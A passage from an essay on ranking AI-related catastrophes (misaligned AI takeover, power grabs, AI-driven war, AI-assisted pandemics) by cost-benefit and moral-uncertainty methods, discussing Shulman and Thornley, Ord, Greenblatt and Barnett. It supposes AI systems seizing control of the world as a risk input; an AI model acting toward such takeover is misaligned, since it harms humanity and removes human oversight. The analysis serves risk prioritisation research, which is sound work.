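However, far more people already work on pandemics. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, put US spending at about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019 and under $100 million a year on catastrophic risk from AI. If each doubling of spending removes about the same share of a risk, an extra dollar does a thirtieth as much for a problem that already gets 30 times the money. For pandemic defence to be ten times as effective per dollar, doubling its spending would have to do 300 times as much as doubling spending on AI safety.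 The AI figure rests on an estimate for 2020 and is almost certainly far too low now, and much of the biosecurity money goes to work that is ill-suited to the worst pathogens. The required ratio is therefore smaller than 300, but it could easily be more than ten.

The necessary advantage also depends on how one values the harm.

| Work on (main inputs) | Counting deaths | Counting lost benefits too | Counting long-run loss |
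|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven great-power war | 5 times | 10 times | 80 times |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 10 times | 20 times | 160 times |
| Power grab | 100 times | 4 times | 4 times |

The table shows how many times as effective as work on takeover each kind of work must be to match it. If pandemic defence is 15 times as effective, it does better than work on takeover on deaths, falls just short once lost benefits are counted, and falls short by a factor of about 11 on long-run loss. Two people who agree on every fact and both rank takeover as the greatest harm can therefore disagree about where the next billion should go. They would agree if pandemic defence were only five times as effective, or 200 times.

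If each doubling of spending removed the same share of every risk, the best way to spend a large budget would be to divide it in proportion to expected harm. If harm is measured in deaths, takeover would get 76%, war 15%, pandemics 8% and power grabs 1%. If it is measured in long-run loss, takeover would get 79%, power grabs 20%, and war and pandemics about 1.5% between them. On these assumptions, the ethical choice between the two measures hardly affects how much to spend on takeover, but it determines whether most of the rest goes to war or to power grabs.

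### Preventing catastrophes for the sake of the living

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people and start from Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the chance of at least one is about 17%. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is about 1.85% a decade. At least five in nine people would die, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

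Ord's 10% for AI includes outcomes in which most people survive, so it overstates the chance of 5 billion deaths. This has little effect on expected deaths, though, because 5 billion is 56% of 9 billion people, and the example's takeover kills 50%. Spreading the risk evenly over the century is harder to defend. Ord gave human-level AI only a 50% chance of arriving by 2120, and many forecasters now expect it within a few years. The main inputs include a 10% chance of takeover by 2050, which implies a risk of about 4% a decade from takeover alone.

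Shulman and Thornley then apply the test that US agencies use for road safety and pollution rules. The test relies on the *value of a statistical life*, which economists estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average.

The package they test would cost about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. More than a third would pay for a Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would look for new pathogens in rivers and wastewater. About $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. They assume that the whole package cuts the risk of catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, and calculate its value to Americans in four steps:

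1. Each American's risk of dying falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

The benefits exceed the cost even at the lowest value per life that the US Department of Transportation uses, $7 million, and the highest discount rate in standard use, 7%. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025. Those years alone are worth $517 billion, so even someone who counts only people alive today should support the package. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

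The 0.1-point figure is a judgment, not an estimate from data. The argument for it is that, across a large set of possible worlds that fit what we know about ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That would remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk.

Ord raised a stronger objection when Shulman and Thornley posted an earlier version, *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that a government can buy parts of the package, so each part should pass the test on its own. If the $10 billion for AI provided three-quarters of the safety, the other $310 billion would buy benefits worth only about $160 billion, and a careful official would refuse to spend most of it. Thornley replied that the test used deliberately pessimistic assumptions and that each measure might pass under realistic ones.

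That reply works better for the United States than for smaller countries. Ord pointed out that Britain has a fifth as many people and puts about a fifth as much value on a life, so the same package is worth about 25 times less to Britain. Even if the package were worth 20 times its cost to Americans, it would be worth less than its cost to Britons. Thornley suggested that countries could share the bill. Ord agreed that this would help but said that treaties are hard to achieve, even when every country would gain.

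The method also fails for large changes in risk. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, point out that the value of a statistical life applies only to small changes in the chance of dying, not to near-certain death. A cut of 0.055 points is small enough for the method to apply. Removing the whole takeover risk in the main inputs would cut everyone's chance of death by five points. At $7 million a life, that would be worth $350,000 to each American and $115 trillion in total, which is several years of national output and more than Americans could pay.

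Martin and Pindyck also show that judging several large catastrophes one at a time can lead to bad policy, even if none of them makes another more likely. In their model, people would permanently give up more than 10% of their consumption to end the threat of major pandemics, in good part because they also face a separate threat of economic collapse. The priority formula treats each risk separately, so it is a reasonable guide to spending the next billion dollars but a poor guide to choosing between programmes that would each cost a tenth of the economy.

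### Whether longtermists would do much more

Shulman and Thornley object that the best-known longtermist argument would justify far too much, though they don't oppose governments protecting future people. Suppose that extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ lives, the lower of Bostrom's figures, and that each is worth $7 million. A $400 billion programme would then be worth its cost if it cut the risk of extinction by about six chances in a trillion, a test that almost any safety measure could pass.

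A government that followed this reasoning might cut pensions and medical care, or pay scientists large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies. It might also build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would soon remove such a government, so Shulman and Thornley call the policy democratically unacceptable.

Ord thinks this is a criticism of one argument, not of longtermism in general. A longtermist can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still limit the sacrifices a government may demand, just as people who care about foreigners as much as their compatriots do not usually want to give away most of their country's income. Ord's long-term target for spending on existential risk is about 1% of world output. Thornley answered that a government can't use such views to decide when to stop spending, because they don't specify how much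 safety a billion dollars has to buy. Ord is probably right about what most longtermists want, but a finance ministry would still need that figure.

Shulman and Thornley also claim that an ordinary cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one. First, the best measures against extinction also save many lives now, so both policies would fund them. Second, safety measures overlap, so each one added removes less risk than it would alone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point.

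The worked example gives their claim some support even for a power grab, which causes so few deaths that a test based on deaths might seem likely to ignore it. If deaths fell evenly across the world, about 165,000 of the 4 million would be American. Removing a tenth of the risk would be worth about $50 billion to Americans after discounting. Current spending on these problems is so low that even the least deadly of the four would justify a large increase.

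Nuclear war is a partial exception. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5% and the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at 0.1%. By his estimates, only one such war in 50 would cause an existential catastrophe, which matches the 2% in the example. Cost-benefit analysis therefore favours work on nuclear risk more than longtermism does. Shulman and Thornley think that moving money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics would achieve little, since the best projects there would already have funding. They add that a nuclear war could leave civilisation more exposed to other disasters, which gives longtermists a further reason to prevent it.

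### Refuges

The two policies differ most over what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, which do little for people alive today but improve humanity's prospects. Their main example is a refuge, a large shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation.

Suppose that a refuge holds 10,000 people and costs $1.65 billion a year. If the chance of catastrophe is 1.85% each decade, the refuge saves at most 185 lives per decade in expectation. Those lives are worth about $1.3 billion, while the refuge costs $16.5 billion over the decade, so it clearly fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. On the total view, the value lies in the descendants of those 10,000 people, and the refuge could be an excellent purchase.

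Shulman and Thornley try to narrow the gap by counting what present people would willingly pay for their moral commitments. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Some economists would leave such payments out when the beneficiaries are other taxpayers, because someone who cares about other people's benefits should also care about their costs, and the two cancel out. But future generations won't pay for today's refuges, so they bear no costs that would offset their benefits.

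It is uncertain whether people would pay even $5. Shulman and Thornley are encouraged that reminders changed people's answers in Schubert and colleagues' experiment. But people can change a survey answer without paying anything, and the Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues gave preventing extinction a fairly low priority.

Longtermists might also doubt that refuges deserve much money. A shelter could help people survive a pandemic or a nuclear winter, but would be little use against AI systems that controlled the planet. In the example, war and pandemics together threaten 0.15% of the future's value. A refuge that halved this loss would do about as much good as removing 1% of the risk of takeover. If pandemics were as likely to end civilisation as the biorisk experts in the 2022 tournament thought, the refuge would do about six times as much good. The case for refuges therefore depends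 on whether civilisation would recover from such disasters, as well as on ethics.

### How long to delay advanced AI

People who disagree about ethics can often agree to spend more on AI safety, because the sums are small compared with what is at stake. Agreeing on how long to delay AI is harder, because more lives are lost with each year of waiting. When Bostrom counts only people alive now, he usually finds that the best delay is under 20 years.

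Greenblatt compared the two sides' stopping points in an informal exchange with Barnett from 20 to 24 December 2023, which began under Barnett's forum question *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023). Barnett suspected that many effective altruists would let 90% of people die of causes such as ageing to cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. Greenblatt replied that such ethical disagreements make little difference to most decisions, and that pausing or speeding up AI is perhaps the most important exception.

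Greenblatt argues that longtermists should keep delaying AI until another year of delay would remove only as much risk as it adds through other dangers, such as a war that leaves a damaged society to build AI carelessly. Greenblatt guessed that this point comes when a further year removes between 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points of risk. Two other figures fall within that range. Ord's estimate of a 3% risk from engineered pandemics over a century is about 0.03 points a year. In the example, the long-run loss from power grabs adds about 0.08 points a year if the danger continues during the delay.

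Greenblatt put the stopping point at about one percentage point a year for a person-affecting view with strongly diminishing returns. In this view, extra wealth adds less and less once people live as well as Americans do now, and extra years of life add less and less after the first 500. The figure is close to the 0.8 points at which a year's delay breaks even if only the deaths of people alive today count.

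These stopping points refer to the yearly gain, not the remaining risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a yearly gain of 0.1 percentage points means the remaining risk is 1%. The table shows how long to wait under each view, treating the example's probability of takeover as the risk of launching now.

| Starting risk, and share of the remaining risk removed each year | Person-affecting: stop at 1 point a year | Longtermist: stop at 0.1 points | Longtermist: stop at 0.01 points |
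|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, one-half | 2 years | 6 years | 9 years |
| 10%, one-tenth | No delay | 22 years | 44 years |
| 10%, one-hundredth | No delay | No delay | 230 years |
| 0.5%, one-tenth | No delay | No delay | 15 years |

Greenblatt expected the person-affecting and longtermist stopping points to lead to similar decisions in most cases. That is roughly true in the first row, where safety research moves quickly, but false in the second, where one side would launch today and the other would wait for decades. The two longtermist columns differ by just as much, not because of ethics but because they make different assumptions about how dangerous the world is without advanced AI.

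Greenblatt also estimated, with low confidence, what ordinary people would choose. People don't seem to care much about radically longer lives, but they care a lot about avoiding the collapse of society and somewhat about the continuity of civilisation. Their stopping point would probably be three to ten times the longtermist one. They also care about the absolute level of danger, so they might never want to build advanced AI if nobody could get the risk below 20%.

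Whoever controls the technology may choose differently from any of these groups. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Spreading safety techniques may therefore fail to reduce existential risk, because a selfish developer may launch sooner once the risk seems acceptable.

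### What Greenblatt and Barnett disagreed about

Barnett first misread the stopping points as levels of total risk and said that delaying until the risk fell below 0.1% would be intolerable from several perspectives. Once Greenblatt explained that they were yearly gains, Barnett found them more reasonable but still too low. Barnett sees no special moral importance in the boundary around our species, and so doesn't think losing human control is uniquely terrible. An AI model trained on Barnett's own writing might seem closer to Barnett than humanity in general does.

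Late in the exchange, each gave rough numbers. Greenblatt thought that AI systems that seized control would achieve 10–30% of the value of a future under human control. Barnett valued aligned AI built tomorrow at 100% and unaligned AI built tomorrow at 15%, which falls within Greenblatt's range. So they largely agreed about how bad a takeover would be, but they disagreed about delaying AI. Barnett valued aligned AI built in 100 years at only 50%, because he expected the people, communities and values that exist now to be mostly gone by then.

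By Barnett's numbers, if the loss from waiting builds up evenly, each year of delay loses half a point of value, while avoiding a takeover saves 85 points. Another year of delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of takeover by more than about 0.6 percentage points. That threshold is much closer to Greenblatt's person-affecting figure than to the longtermist one. Barnett had not thought much about the exact numbers, but Barnett's 2026 essay reaches a similar conclusion.

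Barnett also argued for discounting the distant future heavily because nobody can foresee it. Greenblatt replied that even a 1% yearly discount gives practically no weight to the torture of 10³⁰ people a million years from now, though people today probably have at least a tiny influence on whether it happens. Greenblatt preferred to reduce the weight of the whole distant future once, to perhaps 1% or 10% of its full value, which would still leave it large enough to dominate the calculation.

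Greenblatt claimed that the real dispute is about diminishing returns, not population ethics. Suppose someone cares only about people alive today but thinks that twice the resources would always do them twice as much good. That person should want to use much of the universe to run happy copies of existing people, and should care as much as a longtermist about protecting the long-run future. Greenblatt observed that hardly anyone with a person-affecting view wants this. They mean that they care about existing people, whose needs a tiny fraction of future resources could meet.

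Diminishing returns explain why someone with a person-affecting view can worry little about losing distant galaxies, but the dispute still depends on population ethics. A longtermist can agree that each life gains less and less from extra resources. On the total view, the resources can go to new people instead, and each new good life adds as much as the last. A person-affecting view doesn't count that gain, so the only way to avoid diminishing returns would be to copy people who already exist. It is very doubtful that a copy in another galaxy would benefit the original person. If it wouldn't, returns diminish mostly because only existing people are counted.

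## Combining the valuations under moral uncertainty

People who set priorities for AI risk are often unsure which ethical view to use. Someone might think it 60% likely that only people alive today matter and 40% likely that future people matter just as much. *Moral uncertainty* means having to act while unsure which moral view is correct, and better facts about pathogens or AI won't remove it. Philosophers have proposed several ways to combine such views into one ranking of risks.

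These methods are easiest to compare when the mixture has only two views, one that scores each event by deaths among people now alive and one that scores it by long-run loss. With the main inputs, a takeover ranks first on both views. The main difference is the power grab, which ranks last by deaths and second by long-run loss.

### Acting on the likeliest view

The simplest method, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever view you find most likely. With a 60% to 40% split between the views, that means ranking war second and the power grab last. Its advantage is that you don't have to work out how a death today compares with the loss of a distant century.

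Greaves and Ord point out in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that acting on the view you find most likely can mean acting on one you think is probably wrong. Suppose your credence (degree of belief) is 40% in counting only deaths, 30% in also counting lost benefits, and 30% in longtermism. If you act on the first view, you rank the power grab last, although you have 60% credence in views that rank it second.

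The method's ranking also depends on how you divide up the views. A view that counts only deaths could count them among people alive now or among everyone who will ever actually exist. If you list these as two views at 20% each, neither is your favourite any longer, and the power grab moves from last place to second, even though your beliefs haven't changed.

### Maximising expected moral value

The method that Greaves and Ord find most plausible treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. You multiply the value an outcome has on each view by your credence in that view, then add the results. This requires a common unit. For the two views here, a natural choice is the life of an existing person, which matters equally on both. They differ only over whether future lives count as well. If c is your credence in the total view, the expected loss from an event is

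expected deaths + c × P × L × number of future lives.

The table uses the main inputs, a credence of 1% and the lower of Bostrom's figures, 10¹⁶ future lives.

| Event by 2050 (illustrative) | Expected deaths | Expected future lives lost, weighted at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover | 400 million | 8 trillion |
| Power grab | 4 million | 2 trillion |
| AI-driven great-power war | 80 million | 100 billion |
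| AI-assisted pandemic | 40 million | 50 billion |

The combined ranking is the same as the longtermist one, even though 99% of the credence is in the other view. The power grab ranks above war unless credence in the total view falls below about one in 2.5 million.

Greaves and Ord show that, quite generally, the method comes to agree with the total view as the number of people at stake grows, for any nonzero credence in that view. On the total view, the stakes grow without limit because every extra good life adds as much as the last. Most rival views limit the stakes. A person-affecting view counts a fixed number of people, and on the average view, which ranks outcomes by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, the stakes can't exceed the gap between the best and worst averages.

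They illustrate this with a sacrifice that makes extinction less likely. Suppose humanity would otherwise last a million years, with 7 billion new people each century, or 70 trillion people. People alive today give up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing, which is equivalent to 7 million lives. In return, the chance of extinction falls by one in 100,000, which is worth 700 million lives. The gain is 100 times the loss, so a credence of about 1% in the total view is enough to justify the sacrifice. For a project to settle 100,000 planets, they calculate that a credence of about one in 100 million would be enough.

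The result has exceptions. On a *critical-level view*, a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some positive level. Greaves and Ord show that credences in such views combine to act like credence in a single view, whose critical level is their credence-weighted average. For example, 40% credence in the total view, which has a critical level of zero, and 10% in a view with a critical level of 10 work like 50% in a view with a level of 2. If future lives would mostly fall below the average level, this method treats extinction as an enormous gain.

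Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious rival to the total view would favour risking extinction more and more strongly as the future grows. Thomas discusses a harm-minimisation view that seems to do so, because a larger future contains more bad lives. But if one future life in a thousand were as bad as the others were good, the total view would still prevail unless your credence in harm minimisation were about a thousand times your credence in the total view. This exception therefore matters mainly to people who expect a great deal of misery.

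The ranking depends much more on the size of the future. With the 60 billion future lives implied by Thorstad's bleakest assumptions, a 1% credence does not change the deaths-only ranking, and the power grab ranks above war only once the credence reaches about 7%.

The common unit is also open to dispute. Greaves and Ord compare 4 people, each with a wellbeing of 50, and 16 people, each with a wellbeing of 25. Choosing the larger group lowers the average by 25 and raises the total by 200, so at equal credences the larger group seems better. But the average view doesn't specify how much a point of average wellbeing is worth in points of total wellbeing. If you multiply its numbers by a million, the smaller group comes out better.

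The unit is less arbitrary for the two views in the worked example because both value the lives of existing people. Someone could still argue that a death today matters more if the person-affecting view is true than if the total view is. At a 1% credence in the total view, a death today would have to matter about 25,000 times as much under the person-affecting view for war to rank above the power grab again.

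### When a small credence decides everything

Maximising expected value can let a view that someone almost entirely rejects settle what they do, which many people find absurd. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend it as the default method but take this objection seriously and call it the problem of fanaticism. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain that he should, but has a tiny credence in an absolutist view on which lying is never permissible. If lying is infinitely wrong on that view, the method forbids the lie, however small his credence. Doug should also have some credence in a view on which failing to save the ten people is infinitely wrong. Both options then have some chance of being infinitely bad, and the method gives no answer.

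MacAskill and colleagues reply that the same problem arises without moral uncertainty. Nobody can be completely certain that going to church doesn't lead to an infinitely good heaven, and whatever solves that problem will probably solve Doug's. This fairly answers the charge that moral uncertainty creates a special difficulty, but they admit that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory solution to the church problem.

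A future of 10¹⁶ lives is finite, so the worked example avoids the worst of this. Greaves and Ord ask whether such cases are more like buying insurance or more like *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger promises you any amount of happiness you name in exchange for your wallet. People sensibly insure their homes against fires with much less than a 1% chance of happening. Handing over the wallet seems foolish, even though a large enough promise would give it the higher expected value. They think that acting on the total view to reduce extinction risk is more like insurance, because an honest enquirer should probably give the total view a credence of at least 1%.

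A 1% chance that a moral view is correct is probably too high to dismiss, just as homeowners insure against unlikely fires. But a homeowner's premium takes up a small part of their income, whereas weighting each moral view by its probability lets the 1% view decide where nearly the whole budget goes. Insurers can also check the chance of a fire against past claims, and there is no comparable record for moral views.

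The method also leads to something close to the Repugnant Conclusion. For any world of flourishing people, it ranks a vast enough population with lives barely above the critical level higher, however little credence you have in the views that imply this. Someone who gives the total view only 1% credence because they find the Repugnant Conclusion absurd would have to accept much the same conclusion in practice. Greaves and Ord concede that this looks more like the mugging. They take it as a reason to change the method for extreme cases and keep it for ordinary ones, though they don't think it unreasonable to reject the method altogether.

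### Giving each view an equal say

Another option is to *normalise* the views, which means rescaling their scores so that no view dominates just because its numbers are bigger. The simplest version divides each event's score under a view by that view's total for all four events, so that each view's scores add up to 100%. Each event's combined score is then the average of its two normalised scores, weighted by credence in each view.

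| Event by 2050 (illustrative) | Deaths only, main inputs | Long-run loss, main inputs | Even split, main inputs | Even split, low-takeover inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover | 76% | 79% | 78% | 15% |
| Power grab | 1% | 20% | 10% | 41% |
| AI-driven great-power war | 15% | 1% | 8% | 30% |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 8% | 0.5% | 4% | 15% |

With the main inputs, the power grab now ranks above war only if credence in the longtermist view is at least about 44%, compared with one in 2.5 million before. The drawback is that the combined score doesn't reflect how much is at stake under each view. The table is the same whether the future would contain 60 billion lives or 10¹⁶.

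There are many ways to rescale the scores besides making them add up to 100%. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving every view the same gap between its best and worst options. MacAskill and colleagues argue that this gives too much influence to views that sort almost everything into two categories. They imagine Sophie, who has a 1% credence that lying is absolutely wrong and otherwise accepts a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value. The lower limit is the badness of forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. Lockhart's scale makes a lie under the absolutist view as bad as reaching that limit under the utilitarian one. It therefore implies that Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

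They prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a view's scores spread around their average. To do this, you convert each score to a z-score by subtracting the view's average and dividing by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments that equalizing variances is the right way to give views an equal say. The first is geometric. If you plot a view's scores as a point, with one axis for each option, the views that score all the options equally lie on a straight line. A view on that line can never affect a decision, so distance from the line is a natural measure of a view's influence, and that distance is proportional to the standard deviation. The second argument is based on voting power. With equal variances, a tiny increase in your credence in any view improves your decisions by the same expected amount, measured by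 that view's scores.

In the worked example, preventing each event can be treated as an option. With the main inputs and an even split of credence, rescaling the valuations to equal variance gives the same order as the table, although the power grab is only just ahead of war. With the low-takeover inputs, war ranks first, scoring 0.44 to the power grab's 0.29. The table's last column uses the same probabilities and credences but a different rescaling method, and there the power grab comes first by a clear margin.

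Scaling the two valuations to equal variance can also make the order of two events depend on a third. With the main inputs, the power grab ranks above war, but removing the takeover from the list puts war above the power grab. The takeover's large score widens the spread of both valuations. Removing it reduces the deaths-only spread by more than the longtermist one, so war's lead on the deaths-only valuation counts for more after rescaling.

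MacAskill and colleagues know that their method allows such reversals, but they tentatively prefer to rescale over the options at hand, partly because nobody could list every conceivable option. They add that such reversals are a serious problem in elections, where people can vote tactically, but that tactical voting has no equivalent when weighing moral views. Even without tactical voting, it is still odd for a ranking of wars and power grabs to depend on whether anyone is worried about misaligned AI.

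A more basic question is whether to rescale these views at all. MacAskill and colleagues recommend equal variances only for views whose stakes can't be compared. They agree with the philosopher Andrew Sepielli that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. If little is at stake on one view and a great deal on another, the calculation should reflect that. The deaths-only view and the total view seem easy to compare, because both value an existing life.

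Anyone who uses the 78%, 10%, 8% and 4% in the table therefore needs a reason for rescaling. One option is to deny that the two views share a unit. Governments and foundations have a better one, because their credences might represent the proportions of voters or trustees who hold each view. Rescaling would then give those people a fair say, which they are owed even if their theories are not. An individual who is unsure which view is right can't use that defence.

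### Bargaining between delegates

In a *moral parliament*, each view has delegates in proportion to your credence in it, and the delegates negotiate over what you should do. Bostrom has suggested that a purely person-affecting stance like the one in his timing model could be one caucus in such a parliament.

The person-affecting delegates would ask for spending on pandemic defence and war prevention wherever it saves more lives than spending on preventing takeover. They would also press to launch superintelligence once another year's delay would lower the risk by less than about 0.8 percentage points, the break-even point for people alive today. The longtermist delegates would ask for work on preventing takeover and on stopping anyone from locking in their power. Both groups want to prevent a takeover, so much of the bargaining would be about other issues.

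If the risk of takeover is 10% and each year of delay removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the person-affecting delegates would accept three years of delay but not a fourth. The fourth year would lead to about 62 million deaths and save the equivalent of 58 million lives. The longtermists would still favor it, because it would protect about 0.5% of the future's value even after accounting for the chance of a power grab in the meantime.

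The longtermists also want a refuge costing $16.5 billion over ten years, which would protect less than 0.1% of the future's value and do almost nothing for people alive today. They could offer to spend that money on pandemic defence instead, in exchange for the fourth year of delay. If the first billion saves 1.2 million lives and the rest saves a quarter as many per dollar, the money saves nearly 6 million lives, more than the 4 million lost to the delay, so both sides gain. A fifth year would lose nearly 10 million lives on the person-affecting side's count, so the longtermists would have to offer more for it.

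Without a bargain, the delegates could split the money. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already use something like this to distribute billions of dollars, although no earlier account of moral uncertainty supported it. Suppose each side controls half the budget, and each doubling of spending removes the same share of any risk. If each side ignores the other and divides its half in proportion to its own scores, they arrive at the even split in the table, with 78% for takeover.

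But each side might instead leave some of the shared problem to the other. The longtermists would then put more of their half into power grabs, and the person-affecting delegates would put more of theirs into war and pandemics. If both keep adjusting until neither wants to change its allocation, takeover gets only about 65%, even though each side would give it more than 75% if it controlled both halves. Both would be better off with the 78%, so a binding agreement is worth having even between delegates who agree about the top priority. Lloyd's property rights theory develops this idea of trade and contracts between moral views.

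The usual rule for choosing among agreements is *Nash bargaining*. You measure how much each side gains compared with having no agreement, raise each gain to the power of your credence in that side, and choose the agreement with the largest product. Multiplying all of one side's numbers by a million multiplies every product by the same factor, so the best agreement doesn't change. The two sides therefore don't need a common unit, which is the main attraction of bargaining over maximising expected value.

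However, the result depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. If AI companies would then press ahead at full speed, the person-affecting delegates would lose the three years of delay they want, but they could still demand concessions for any longer delay. If a ban would take effect, the longtermists have the stronger bargaining position. Neither moral view determines which of these to assume. Some decisions, such as whether to launch superintelligence, are also hard to divide.

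### What the parliament tools show

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built the Moral Parliament Tool for trying out these methods. The user fills a parliament with delegates for different worldviews, which differ on who matters, how much future people count, what makes life go well and how much risk to accept. The tool scores hypothetical charitable projects under each worldview and divides a budget among them using whichever rule the user chooses.

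The team used a 2019 survey to model the effective altruism movement as a parliament, with about two-thirds of the seats going to utilitarians. The parliament had to divide money among nine projects in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risk. Following the most likely moral view favoured the projects on catastrophic risk. Maximising expected value split the money between shrimp welfare and AI. Ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare, while approval voting and Nash bargaining spread the money across all three areas.

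In another test, the team raised the assumed benefits of a project on existential threats tenfold. The project had done poorly under every rule they tried. With the higher benefits, it became a favourite under expected value and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting. Person-affecting delegates who count only people alive now didn't change their scores. Estimates of the size of the future differ by far more than a factor of ten, so the choice of rule also determines how much those estimates matter.

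*Navigating donation dilemmas* (Clatterbuck 2025) describes a newer version in which users can replace the worldviews and projects by editing a spreadsheet. Rethink Priorities used it to build parliaments for subjects including healthcare and farmed animals, and a user could enter the four AI events the same way.

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that uses a successor to the tool to divide real donations, along with a version for individual donors called the Donor Compass. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how the choice of method can change the result. In its example, a donor has $10 million, a 20% credence in a longtermist worldview, and an 80% credence in a worldview that values the same things but distrusts the most optimistic estimates. If each worldview directs a share of the money proportional to the donor's credence in it, $8 million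 goes to GiveWell, which funds global health programmes, and $2 million goes to Sentinel Bio, which works on preventing catastrophic pandemics. If the donor maximises expected value, Sentinel Bio gets all $10 million.

The longtermist scores are around 10³¹, while GiveWell's is about 20,000, so the 80% credence in scepticism makes no practical difference. But the sceptical worldview gives Sentinel Bio an enormous negative score, because the model's most likely outcome for the far future is slightly harmful. Based on the published scores, Sentinel Bio would rank below GiveWell if the longtermist credence fell below about 4%. The result therefore also depends on a forecast of whether the work would backfire.

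### Telling the method from the ethics

Changing only the method, while keeping the facts and credences fixed, shows how much the method matters. Any change in the ranking then comes from the method rather than the ethical views. You can also work out the credence at which two events swap places. The table shows how much credence the longtermist view needs for the power grab to rank above war.

| Method | Main inputs | Low-takeover inputs |
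|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest view | 50% | 50% |
| Maximise expected value, 10¹⁶ future lives | 0.00004% | 0.00004% |
| Maximise expected value, 60 billion future lives | 7% | 7% |
| Make each view's scores add up to 100% | 44% | 41% |
| Give each view the same variance | 45% | 53% |

Someone with a 20% credence in longtermism would rank the power grab above war if they maximised expected value, with either size of future, and below war with any of the other methods. The choice of method matters more to this person than moving their credence to 10% or 30%. Someone with a 90% credence would get the same order from every method, so they could ignore the choice. On the main inputs, the takeover comes first under every method in the table because it comes first on both views.

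It also helps to add or remove an event, or split one view into two, and see whether the rest of the ranking changes. *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments*, an essay from Rethink Priorities, argues that small changes to the list of projects can radically change what these methods recommend. It also argues that the choice of method may matter more than the choice of ethical theory, particularly for people who spread their credence thinly over many theories.

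Credences that shift with the subject are another warning sign. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that when credences depend on context, some methods can rank one option above another even though every moral theory under consideration ranks them the other way round. A similar failure occurs in the worked example if you score the pandemic by the future lives it might prevent and the takeover only by its victims. The pandemic then looks more than 10,000 times as bad, although both views rank the takeover higher. This can easily happen by accident when a ranking combines figures from biosecurity campaigners, who stress the threat to civilisation, with figures from sceptics about AI, who count only deaths.

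Rethink Priorities handles the disagreement between methods by assigning a credence to each one. According to its *Methodology*, its model runs six methods separately and averages the six allocations. The fund used this combined recommendation to distribute more than $700,000 in its first round. Averaging prevents any single method from controlling the whole budget, but it is itself another method, and credences in methods are at least as hard to defend as credences in moral views. Averaging can also hide the disagreement. A donor who sees a recommendation to spend 10% of the money on preventing power grabs can't tell whether all six methods recommended about 10%, or whether one recommended 60% and the others nothing.

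## Testing how far the ranking depends on the ethical choice

Two people who rank AI risks differently can find out why by changing one thing at a time. First they rank the events by deaths and again by long-run loss, using the same probabilities both times. Any change in the order comes from the ethical choice. Then they keep one valuation and swap in the other person's probabilities, so any change comes from their disagreement about the facts. The worked example has two sets of inputs, one with a 10% chance of takeover and the other with 0.5%. Ranking each set both ways gives four rankings, listed with the worst event first.

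| Valuation | Main inputs | Low-takeover inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among people now alive | Takeover, war, pandemic, power grab | War, pandemic, takeover, power grab |
| Long-run loss | Takeover, power grab, war, pandemic | Power grab, takeover, war, pandemic |

Each ranking contains six pairs of events. With the main inputs, switching from counting deaths to counting long-run loss reverses two pairs, because the power grab moves above war and the pandemic. With the low-takeover inputs, the same switch reverses five pairs, and only war and the pandemic keep their order. Changing the takeover probability reverses two pairs for someone who counts deaths and one for someone who counts long-run loss. By this measure, the ranking depends more on the ethical choice than on the takeover probability.

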